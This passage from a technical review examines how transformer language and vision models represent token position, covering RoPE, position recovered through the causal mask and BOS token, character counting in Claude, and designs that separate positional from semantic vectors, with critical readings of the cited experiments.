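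With 64 dimensions each for tokens and positions, all 120 token–position products are linearly independent, so the learned matrix can map each one to any vector, independently of the others. A good fit therefore shows that the network's vector is close to a sum of one vector per pair, but it doesn't show that the vectors for "7 in first place" and "7 in second place" have anything in common.

To test this more directly, Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as token 7 in second place, and then used it on sequences containing those pairs. A formula with an unrelated vector for each pair could not predict the missing ones. For the simple recurrent networks, the second network still made no mistakes. For the GRU that copies, accuracy fell to 82 per cent. If that figure counts individual tokens, it is weak evidence, because getting only the token from the missing pair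 wrong each time would give about 83 per cent. For the three sentence-embedding models, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variance on sentences with missing pairs, compared with 97 per cent on others, but most of each sentence was familiar.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a probe that shares vectors across combinations of square and state. The probe decodes the board from a model trained on the game Othello, using one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three states a square can have (empty, own piece or opposing piece). Separate linear probes would need a direction for each of the 192 combinations.

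### Identifiers for items in a list

A transformer keeps a vector at every position, so it can leave each item of a list in place and look it up when needed, rather than packing the whole list into one vector. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes attention as approximate binding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The approximation is best when the keys are near-orthogonal and each query attends to few positions.

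To look something up, a model still needs a way to link related items. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds one identifier vector to "Alice" and a matching one to "France", and a different matching pair to "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose identifier matches his. Addition is enough here because each vector holds one item and one identifier, just as each input vector holds one token and one position.

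To test this in Meta's LLaMA 30B, they estimated the average difference between the two identifiers and used it to swap them.

- Swapping the identifiers of the two countries reduced accuracy from at least 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, because the model now gave each person the other's city.
- Swapping those of the two people had the same effect.
- Swapping both restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent.
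- Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The identifier is separate from the token's position in the sequence. LLaMA uses RoPE, so Feng and Steinhardt could change the position assigned to each name without changing its vector. Moving the two names past each other left the answers almost unchanged. The identifiers also form a continuous space in which the model confuses close neighbours and distinguishes distant ones. Identifiers taken from three other tasks gave 71 to 87 per cent accuracy on lists of three, where chance is 33 per cent. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task that the model solved by another method.

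Later work connects these identifiers with the order in which items are mentioned. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study that found a low-dimensional subspace encoding each item's place in that order. Moving an entity's vector along the subspace made the model pair the entity with a different attribute.

Order alone works poorly in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three ways of finding an answer by copying a vector from one prompt into another. In the receiving prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After the copy, made at the last token just before the model retrieves its answer, each mechanism predicts a different reply:

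| What the copied vector specifies | Answer |
|---|---|
| Second place in the list (positional) | Jam |
| The word "Ann" (lexical) | Ale |
| A direct pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | Pie |

With 20 items, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but explained only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers were items near the right place, so the positional information there was approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise. A formula combining all three matched the model's distribution of answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using only the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every item equal probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, all of which use RoPE.

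The model needs the direct pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. So when asked who loves tea, the model can't find Tim by searching for a vector that contains "tea". But *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that an earlier vector can still hold an address, which a later vector then associates with the value.

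The order and word signals also appear to be at least partly separable inside attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies one subspace of the queries and keys for order and another for words.

### Ordinal position under three schemes

If a model finds items by their order, the way it receives positional information should affect how well it finds them. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. One uses RoPE and full attention in all 30 layers. In the other two, half the layers are local, meaning that each token can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. One of these two uses RoPE in every layer, and the other uses it only in the local layers.

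The prompts listed 20 objects in lettered boxes, as in "the hat is in Box Z". Enouen and Galhotra took the 1,280-dimensional residual vector at each box letter, as it entered layer 15, and trained linear probes to predict the item's place in the list and the object in the box. They trained each probe on 1,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated this eight times. Chance is 5 per cent for the place and about 1.2 per cent for the object. These are the results for models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, along with the share of answers that followed the place or the object when Enouen and Galhotra copied vectors between prompts:

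| Model | Probe for place | Probe for object | Answers by place | Answers by object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 94.8% | 99.0% | 17.6% | 56.6% |
| RoPE, half the layers local | 91.6% | 98.8% | 19.4% | 46.6% |
| RoPE in local layers only | 82.7% | 99.4% | 10.0% | 68.6% |

The vector at a box letter holds at least two pieces of information besides the letter itself that a linear probe can read: the object mentioned a few tokens earlier and the place in the list. None of these models adds a position vector at the input, so the layers must have added the information about place. Further training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens barely changed the probe results.

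Enouen and Galhotra suggest that removing RoPE from the full-attention layers makes it harder to form ordinal identifiers, so the model learns to rely on content instead. The last row of the table fits this explanation. The middle row shows that a more accurate probe doesn't always mean the model uses the information more, since that model's place probe is 3 points less accurate than the first model's, yet slightly more of its answers follow the place. Because every item uses the same sentence pattern, an item's place is closely correlated with its token position, so the probe can't show whether the model counts items or tracks distance from the start.

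Enouen and Galhotra found the same shift towards content in a broader comparison of 22 publicly available models on 29 tasks. They divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was between 0.59 and 1.85 in the 13 models that treat position the same way in every layer, and between 0.28 and 0.53 in the nine that treat it differently across layers. These models differ in many other respects, so the three matched models are better evidence about the cause.

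The shift helps with some tasks and hurts with others. When the model had to return all of several requested values from a long text, accuracy was 35.0 per cent with RoPE throughout and 85.7 per cent with RoPE only in local layers. When it had to pick one of four keys that shared two of their four words, accuracy was 84.6 per cent with RoPE throughout and 57.4 per cent with RoPE only in local layers. The model with local layers and RoPE throughout also did worse on this second task, at 75.4 per cent, although it had not shifted towards content, so weaker use of order can't explain the whole loss.

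## Models that add no position vector

In most current language models, the input to the first layer is just the token embedding, x = E[t]. A token therefore starts as the same vector at every position, and any positional information in the residual stream has to come from the layers.

### Rotating queries and keys

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let R(i) be the rotation for position i. Undoing one rotation and applying another leaves only the difference between them, R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j − i), so the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j is

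R(i)q · R(j)k = q · R(j − i)k.

Suppose a pair of coordinates rotates by 30° per position, and q and k are both (1, 0) before the rotation. With q at position 5 and k at position 3, their angles are 150° and 90°, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. The dot product is also 0.5 at positions 105 and 103.

Each pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed. With 128 coordinates per head and a base of 10,000, the fastest pair rotates 57° per position, while the slowest rotates less than 7° over 1,000 positions. A head can use the slow pairs to compare tokens almost regardless of the distance between them.

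RoPE rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head but not the values. It therefore changes how heavily the head weights each value and adds no position vector to the residual stream.

It also changes the form of the score. In GPT-2's first layer, token terms and position terms add up. In a rotary model they multiply. Suppose a head's query for token t is a constant a plus a token-specific part q_t, and its key for token u is a constant b plus k_u. The dot product is then

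a · R(j − i)b + q_t · R(j − i)b + a · R(j − i)k_u + q_t · R(j − i)k_u.

Only the first term is independent of both tokens, so a general preference for nearby tokens must come from the constants. The other three terms each depend on distance and on at least one of the tokens.

### Counting with the causal mask

A rotary model's attention scores depend on position only through the offsets between tokens, but the model can still tell position 50 from position 100 because the causal mask gives a token at position 100 twice as many tokens to attend to.

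The simplest case is a head that gives every permitted token the same score, which a rotary head can do by setting its queries to zero. At position i, each of the i tokens gets a weight of 1/i. If the value is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, the head outputs 1/i at position i. It writes this number to an unused direction of the residual stream, where a later layer can read it.

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) use this construction to prove that one layer can recover absolute position without any position scheme. Their proof requires three coordinates. The first is 1 in every token embedding, which makes all the keys equal. The second is 1 only for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many models place before every text, and the third receives the result. They also prove that later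 layers can turn absolute positions into relative ones. For example, a query containing (−i, 1) and a key containing (1, j) have the dot product j − i.

Without position vectors, a model can't distinguish positions in a run of identical tokens unless a different token comes first. If a text repeats a single token from the first position on, all the value vectors in a layer are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. Every position then gets the same attention output and the same MLP output in every layer. This holds for rotary models too, since rotations change only the attention weights.

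Counting this way becomes less precise at later positions. The values at neighbouring positions differ by 1/i − 1/(i + 1), which is 0.5 at the start but only about 0.0001 at position 100. A later layer would need very little noise, or a much larger signal, to tell positions 100 and 101 apart. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also points out that a model can do less with an activation of 1/i than with added position vectors.

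*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) describes another source of position information, the similarity of nearby embeddings. Uniform attention can produce this similarity because its averages at positions 100 and 101 share 100 values, which makes them almost the same vector. If the values are independent random vectors with mean zero, the cosine between the averages at positions i and j is √(i/j) for i < j. That is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400.

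Averaging over texts would miss this kind of information. Each text has its own random vectors, so the mean across texts is close to zero at every position, and Song and Zhong's method would assign the similarity between neighbours to the remainder.

### Early models without a position scheme

Researchers first established that the mask can supply position by training models with no position scheme. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) compared four schemes in next-token models with 1.3 billion parameters and in smaller models that fill in missing words. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

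| Scheme | Next-token model | Missing-word model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoids | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The missing-word models, which have no causal mask, failed without a position scheme, but the next-token model did almost as well without one. Haviv and colleagues trained probes on each of its layers and found no positional information at the input, but a clear signal within four layers. By the middle of the network, the probes predicted position about as well as in the model with learned vectors. They were most accurate near the start of the text, as the shrinking gaps between successive values of 1/i would suggest. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on their order.

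Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks such as copying and addition, then tested them on longer inputs. Models without a position scheme did at least as well as those with T5's relative bias, and their attention patterns were closest to T5's. Models with RoPE or added sinusoids generalized poorly. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* instead reports that models with added position vectors generalize better than models with no scheme. Its explanation is that the later position vectors never appeared in Kazemnejad and colleagues' training, while every position vector appeared in its own, as in ordinary language-model training.

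### Two sources in rotary models

In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much the attention of rotary models depends on absolute position. They predicted each head's scores from the offset alone, fitting a separate value for each offset, then added the two absolute positions as predictors. They call the resulting increase in the share of variance explained "leakage". It averages less than 0.02 over all heads, although one Mistral head reaches 0.24. In Llama, random tokens give about the same leakage as Wikipedia text.

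Ruscio and colleagues identify two sources. One is the softmax denominator. If a head's score is a function f of the offset, the attention weight is

exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, where Z_i = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i − 1)).

The numerator depends only on the offset, but the denominator, Z_i, gains a term with every position. This effect lasts further into the text for heads whose attention fades more slowly. If attention fades over about 5 tokens, Z_i reaches 98 per cent of its final value by position 20, while a head that fades over 50 tokens takes until position 200.

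The other source is positional information already in the residual stream, which they trace partly to the vector at the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on its own embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, this vector was identical across eight prompts that began with the same BOS token. It also becomes very long, growing in Llama from 1.1 at the input to 594 after six layers, about 14 times the typical length at later positions.

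Many heads attend strongly to the vector at the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS eight positions later, the attention moved with it. In Llama and Mistral, the heads that attend to BOS most write similar outputs in every text. Qwen 2.5 3B has no BOS, so its first vector varies with the first word. In two of its heads, that word's identity explains 91 and 86 per cent of the variation along the main output direction.

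The two sources can combine, much as in the 1/i construction. The first token provides a constant vector, and the growing denominator determines how much of it a head writes at each position.

### Removing the mask and replacing BOS

Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models to separate the sources of leakage, and attributed the leakage that remained to the residual stream. The table shows leakage at the first five positions, where it is highest, and two whole-model measurements of the share that remained without the mask.

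| | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage at the first five positions | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| The same without the mask | 0.114 | 0.161 | 0.050 |
| Share remaining, from the average over all heads | 35% | 12% | 9% |
| Share remaining, averaged over layers | 62% | 66% | 21% |

The last two rows conflict. In Llama, 50 to 70 per cent of the leakage remained in every layer, so the average over all heads can't be 35 per cent if both rows come from the same measurements. Only Qwen's place at the bottom is the same in both.

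Ruscio and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. Qwen spaces its rotation frequencies differently, which they think hides positional information in the stream. In Mistral, the share that remained rose from about 50 per cent in the first layer to about 90 per cent by layer 25, and they attribute this to its sliding window, which limits how far back a token can attend. But the texts were only 256 tokens long, so Mistral 7B's original window of 4,096 tokens would have excluded nothing. The three models also differ in many other ways, so the experiment can't isolate either cause.

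Another problem is that removing the mask left only half the leakage in Mistral's first layer. All of it should have remained, because the mask acts after the head computes its scores and so can't change them in a rotary model's first layer. The measurements may include the softmax, although Ruscio and colleagues define leakage on the scores before it.

Without the mask, the softmax denominator sums over the same number of tokens at every position. Unless a head ignores distance, the denominator still varies near the ends of the text, where most or all of the other tokens are on one side. Some of the early leakage attributed to the residual stream could come from this effect.

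The most direct test of the first position's role used Llama 3.2 3B without the mask. Replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token reduced leakage at the first five positions from 0.115 to 0.068. Ruscio and colleagues emphasize this 40 per cent reduction, which is relative to the leakage that remained without the mask and equals about 16 per cent of the leakage in the unmodified model. Replacing the first position's vector with an average of later vectors reduced leakage by 22 per cent when done in one middle layer, but increased it by 28 per cent when done in every layer. They attribute the increase to the variation this introduces at a position that is normally constant.

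The test shows that BOS matters, but it doesn't confirm the whole explanation. Without the mask, the first token can attend to the rest of the text, so its vector no longer depends only on its own embedding. Part of the effect may also come from the BOS token itself rather than its position, because BOS always comes first and a head that favours it appears to favour position 1. The first token is the source in one-third of the permitted pairs at the first five positions, and in less than half a per cent of those after position 200.

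Ruscio and colleagues did not isolate the other 60 per cent. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing the single direction that best predicts position reduced leakage by 3 per cent. Switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token reduced it by 8 per cent, while switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17 per cent. The positional information seems to be spread over many heads and directions.

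### Stored and recomputed position in vision transformers

Vision transformers allow a cleaner comparison, because some add position vectors and others use RoPE. They cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and use no causal mask. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied four models of each kind, all with 12 blocks and a grid of 14 by 14 patches. They shuffled the contents of the patches, then measured whether patches close together on the grid still had similar vectors. Any such pattern must come from position.

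| | Added vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Structure at the input | Present | None |
| Share of its peak | 54–93% after two blocks | 68–100% after four blocks |
| Intervention | Position features set to zero after two blocks | Rotations off in the first six blocks, then restored |
| Structure in the last block | Little or no recovery | 50–71% of the intact level |

In the models with added vectors, 18 to 24 of the 3,840 sparse autoencoder features were position features. Most respond to a band of one or two rows or columns, and together they cover the grid. In the main model, setting these features to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch from 99.7 to 22.9 per cent.

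Classification also depends on these features. Swapping them between patches of the same image reduced accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points more than swapping them between patches at the same position in different images, which reduced it by less than one point. But the features don't hold all the positional information. When Mannes and colleagues restored the part of each vector that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, the probe's accuracy rose to between 57 and 93 per cent, depending on the model.

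In the rotary models, half the coordinate pairs rotate with the row and half with the column. Turning off the row rotations reduced row prediction to chance and lowered column prediction by at most 7 points. Turning off the column rotations had the opposite effect.

The return of positional information in the rotary models is partly expected, because restoring the rotations gives later blocks a new source of it. How much returns, and which blocks contribute most, differs between models. One model recovered 71 per cent of its positional structure with rotations in only the last six blocks, and 48 per cent with rotations in only the first six. Another, DINOv3, recovered 50 per cent with the last six and 85 per cent with the first six.

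Most of the heads that rebuild position specialize in rows or columns. Keeping one such head's rotations off during recovery lowered row accuracy by 5.2 points and column accuracy by 0.1 points. In all three rotary classifiers, losing the head most important for rebuilding position reduced classification accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points, more than losing any other head did. When the early rotations were on, losing it reduced accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

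Rotations give only the offsets between patches, so finding absolute position again requires a fixed reference, which the edge of the image provides. After four blocks, probes identified the row or column of patches at the border with 95 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with only 14 to 56 per cent for patches in the centre. When attention to the model's extra tokens, which don't represent patches, was blocked, accuracy at the border was still 72 to 91 per cent. These results support the idea that attention can reveal the ends of a sequence even without a causal mask, since a patch at the edge has neighbours on only one side.

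Another model used both added position vectors and rotations. Removing the rotations slightly raised a probe's accuracy at reading exact position, from 85.1 to 88.6 per cent, but cut classification accuracy from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. The classifier depended on the rotations even though the added vectors still encoded each patch's position.

The two sets of models also differ in training, except for one model with added vectors and one rotary model that shared a training recipe. These two reached the same accuracy, and position still appeared at the input only in the model with added vectors. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare because Mannes and colleagues edited features in one group and rotations in the other. Autoencoders also distorted the rotary models too much to be reliable, so the lack of similar features in those models is weaker evidence.

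### A count of characters

Language models can also compute positions that no position encoding provides. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends, which depends on the number of characters since the last line break. RoPE and position tables encode positions in tokens, which vary in length, so they don't provide this character count.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. They averaged the residual stream in an early layer for every count from 1 to 150. Six directions held 95 per cent of the variance of these averages, which formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three directions. When they replaced the contents of this six-dimensional subspace with those for a different count,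 they changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The previous line break is the starting point for the count, much as BOS is for a whole text. Each counting head in the first layer attends to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The model in effect multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but different heads change over different ranges, so their sum follows a curve. Five first-layer heads account for 93 per cent of the variance in the count.

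Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a way to avoid two problems. A straight line would need long vectors, and a separate direction for each count would use too many dimensions. This explanation also fits GPT-2's helix, an early example they cite. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve, so the shape can arise without a language model.

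Other heads detect the end of a line by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. The directions for these two quantities in the residual stream have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The query and key matrices of one head rotate them so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width, and the head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets.

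Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When these representations are added, a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from averages, and it ranked a real line break above a place without one 91 per cent of the time.

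### Separating a position that the model computes

In a rotary model, the input vector contains only token information, so there is no positional information to separate from it. The divisor in the first LayerNorm also depends only on the token.

In later layers, as in GPT-2, errors are smallest when two quantities occupy perpendicular subspaces. Claude's line-break decision uses this arrangement for two computed counts, instead of a token embedding and a position embedding. When Claude's heads have to match two quantities, such as the count and the line width, they align them rather than keeping them perpendicular.

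The main difference is that a computed position can depend on the words, whereas GPT-2's P[i] is the same in every text. For example, a head might measure position by its attention to the first token. At position 10, equal attention to all ten tokens gives the first a weight of 1/10. If one of the other nine attracts five times as much attention, that weight falls to 1/14, and a later layer that treats the weight as 1/i would compute position 14. Claude's character count can go wrong in a similar way. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, drew some heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

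Researchers therefore have to estimate the position part of a rotary model's residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) estimates it for the Pythia models by averaging the middle-layer stream at each position over 32 sequences of random tokens. This reduces the token noise only to about 18 per cent of its original size. The remaining noise matters in a model such as Llama 2, whose position part is small compared with the rest of the vector. Because the method uses random tokens, it also can't measure how position interacts with the words of ordinary text.

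The estimate applies to one layer, and position can change in the next layer. To change a word's position in GPT-2, a researcher can replace one row of P at the input. In a rotary model, later heads can compute the original position again, so the researcher has to change the rotations as well.

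## Designs that give token and position separate room

When a model adds the position embedding to the token embedding, each attention head has to apply the same query and key matrices to both. Some designs keep the two separate, and comparing these designs with additive models could show whether adding the embeddings hurts performance. But most of these designs also differ in other ways, which makes the comparisons hard to interpret.

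### The objection to the cross terms

In *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, Ke, He and Liu (2020) object to adding word and position vectors because of the four terms this produces in a first-layer attention score. A head applies the same matrices to words and positions, although a word's vector encodes meaning and a position's vector encodes a place in a list. Two of the terms also compare words directly with positions, but Ke and colleagues knew of little evidence that a word and its absolute position are strongly related. BERT's training makes a strong relation even less likely because it packs sentences together partly at random, so a word can end up almost anywhere.

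"Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training" plots the four token and position terms of the attention score for a pretrained BERT. Both cross terms, which pair a token with a position, look nearly uniform. The paper concludes that these terms are noisy and may make training less efficient.

But a uniform term does little harm, because the softmax cancels a token–position term that is the same for every source position. The plots therefore suggest that BERT makes little use of the cross terms, much like the first layer of GPT-2 small, where removing them changed attention least. If each plot averages over a batch of sentences, though, it could hide preferences that only certain words have.

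Ke and colleagues' remedy is to leave position out of the input sum and give it its own matrices. The score becomes

s(i, j) = [(x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) + (p_i U_Q) · (p_j U_K)] / √(2d_h),

where x_i is the residual vector, p_i is the position embedding, and U_Q and U_K read only positions. The 2 keeps the score at its usual scale, because the sum of two independent terms has twice the variance of one. All layers share U_Q and U_K, so the model can compute the position term once and reuse it. The extra matrices add about 1 per cent to BERT's parameters.

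Ke and colleagues also changed how position affects CLS, the token at the start of the input that BERT uses to summarize the whole input. Many heads give more weight to nearby positions, which could bias CLS toward the first few words. They therefore replaced the position scores for attention to and from CLS with learned constants.

### Where the gain came from

Ke and colleagues tested these changes step by step on GLUE, a set of English tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

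| Model | GLUE average | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| BERT with added position embeddings | 82.96 | – |
| Separate matrices, cross terms kept | 83.64 | 0.68 |
| Separate matrices, cross terms removed | 83.81 | 0.17 |
| The same, with CLS freed from position | 84.47 | 0.66 |

The full method also trained faster. After 300,000 steps it scored 83.33, already above ordinary BERT's score after a million.

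Removing the cross terms accounts for only 0.17 of the total gain of 1.51 points. It raised seven of the nine scores in the average and lowered the other two. Ke and colleagues conclude from this step that removing them "does not affect the performance". The experiment is therefore weak evidence for their claim that these terms do harm.

The first step is harder to interpret because it changes two things. Ordinary BERT adds position once, at the input, while the other three models supply it to the attention scores in every layer. The gain of 0.68 could come from the separate matrices or from supplying position in every layer.

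More than half of the total gain comes from one task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The CoLA score rose from 55.2 to 63.1. CoLA has only about 8,500 training examples, so its scores may vary more between runs than those of the larger tasks.

### Other explanations for the gain

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2021) reply in *A Simple and Effective Positional Encoding for Transformers* that some successful methods also have cross terms. For example, a 2018 method by Shaw and colleagues adds a vector for the distance between two tokens to the key, so the query's token is compared with a position vector. Chen and colleagues trained models with each method and tested them on GLUE and on XTREME, which measures how well training on English tasks carries over to other languages.

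| Method | Token–position comparison in the score | GLUE | XTREME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position added at the input | Yes | 84.8 | 55.3 |
| Shaw and colleagues | Yes | 85.2 | 58.2 |
| Ke and colleagues | No | 85.2 | 57.5 |
| T5's relative bias | No | 85.2 | 58.6 |

The three methods that put position into the attention score all outperform adding it at the input, whether or not the score includes a cross term comparing tokens with positions. This suggests that where position enters matters more than whether there is a cross term.

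Chen and colleagues reran the version of Ke and colleagues' method that also includes a relative bias, and found a much smaller gain over input addition than the original paper did. On the same GLUE tasks, the gain was 0.4 points in the rerun and 1.7 in the original. Most of the difference comes from CoLA, where the gain was 0.9 points in the rerun and 8.4 in the original.

One argument for separating token and position is that adding their vectors limits the rank of the attention scores. A head's scores for a text form a table with a row and a column for each position, and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Since each score is the dot product of two vectors with 64 coordinates, the rank can't exceed 64, which token and position have to share. A separate position term with its own 128 coordinates raises the limit to 192.

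Their tests only partly support this explanation. In one version of their method, widening the position term from 64 to 128 coordinates raised the XTREME score from 58.0 to 58.9, but widening it to 512 lowered it to 57.5. A low rank also doesn't prevent sharp attention, since two key coordinates can be enough to pick out the previous token.

Chen and colleagues also point out that adding the token and position embeddings gives both the same gradient at each place in a text. The two tables can still learn different things, because each row of P receives gradients from every text that reaches its position, while each row of E receives them only where its token occurs.

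### What an additive model can already do

An additive model can have separate matrices without separate vectors. Suppose the token and position parts of the input lie in independent subspaces, so that a linear map T recovers the token part e from the sum and another, R, recovers the position part p. The model can then use the single matrix TW + RU, which gives

(e + p)(TW + RU) = eW + pU.

This applies W to the token and U to the position, just as separate matrices would. A head can also remove the cross terms by writing the token to some of its 64 key coordinates and the position to the rest. This leaves fewer coordinates for each, which is the limit Chen and colleagues describe.

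In trained models the recovery is only approximate, and LayerNorm still divides the token and position parts by the same number. But position and token embeddings are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, so its heads can suppress most of the cross terms. Heads can also keep cross terms that are useful, as one head does in the small image model that Yamamoto and colleagues studied.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, use separate vectors for content and relative position, but they keep both cross terms and drop the position–position term. Removing either cross term lowered accuracy on a reading-comprehension test from 71.7 to below 70 per cent. Ke and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because DeBERTa's cross terms compare a word with a distance rather than an absolute position. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), DeBERTa is still widely used,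 for example in models that score other models' answers.

### Concatenating instead of adding

Concatenation separates token and position at the input, but the designer must choose how many coordinates each gets. *Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* (2026) tests this choice in models of magnets whose particles each point up or down. With 30 particles, the split hardly mattered. With 256 particles and 256 dimensions, giving the tokens too many coordinates worsened the results. Two were enough because there are only two tokens. A language model's much larger vocabulary would need a different split.

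*Fusion Matters* compares addition with concatenation followed by a learned matrix that restores the original width. On short news items, addition scored 91.2 per cent and concatenation 90.9. On long scientific papers, the result depended on the type of position vector:

| Position vectors | Added | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sinusoids | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| Learned | 62.3% | 60.8% |

This pattern is expected, because the extra matrix allows new inputs only when the position vectors are fixed. The evidence is weak, however. With learned vectors, the two methods differ by less than the variation between runs. The preprint also gives two different standard deviations, 0.32 and 1.07, for the same average accuracy of added sinusoids.

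### An encoder with two streams

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) describes a model that fills in missing words, like BERT, and keeps token and positional information separate throughout most of the network. Each token enters as two vectors, a position vector of 48 numbers and a semantic vector of 720, and both pass through six layers.

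The semantic and position vectors each have their own normalization and their own query, key and value matrices. A head's attention score is the sum of a semantic score, a position score and a learned bias for the distance between the tokens, with no cross terms between the two kinds of vector. The head applies the same attention weights to both kinds but keeps their outputs separate. Only the MLP combines them. It takes all 768 numbers as input and computes a separate update for each vector. The final prediction uses only the 720 semantic numbers.

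Lequeu and colleagues compared this model with three others that had the same number of layers and heads and the same training data. One added learned position embeddings, another used a relative bias, and the third used RoPE. All three had a model dimension of 720, so the separated model had about 6 per cent more parameters.

In the separated model, two directions account for 94.1 per cent of the variance in the learned position table, compared with 23.4 per cent in the additive model. Separation may not be the cause, because the separated model also has a relative bias. That bias can represent the order of nearby words, so the position vectors can encode just a rough location. The additive model has to encode both in its position embeddings.

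The position vectors also pick up information from the words. In deeper layers, the position vectors of tokens in the same sentence move closer together and farther from those of other sentences. This did not happen when Lequeu and colleagues gave each stream its own MLP, so the model needs some mixing between the streams to represent sentence boundaries in the position stream.

### Position by layer

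To find out where the models keep positional information, Lequeu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each token's position in a 512-token document. The table gives R², the share of the variation in position that a probe predicts.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added position embeddings | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
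| Separated, both vectors | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | – |
| Separated, semantic vector only | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Position information drops sharply in the additive model's last layer, although the paper's text gives an R² of 0.34 there instead of 0.24. The table has no last-layer figure for the separated model's full vector, because training never adjusts the position part at that point, where neither a later layer nor the final prediction uses it. A separate probe could still recover position there. This is unsurprising, since the residual connection carries it forward and nothing in training pushes the model to remove it.

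A further experiment suggests that the prediction step causes the fading. Lequeu and colleagues trained another separated model that used all 768 numbers to predict the missing words. Its probe results were similar to the original's through layer 5, but position faded in the last layer. Leaving the position vector out of the prediction therefore preserves position, which separate vectors alone don't do.

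The smaller difference in layer 5 (0.92 against 0.82) must have another cause, because the separated model's result there was similar with both prediction methods. The cause could be the separation, the relative bias or the extra dimensions.

Another probe predicted which sentence of the document a token belonged to and gave almost the same results. This adds little, because sentence number and token position rise together through a document. But when a probe predicted how far a token was through its own sentence, R² was as high as 0.76 from the semantic vector and never exceeded 0.06 from the position vector. Even with 48 dimensions reserved for position, the model keeps this kind of positional information in the semantic vector.

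### Downstream tasks

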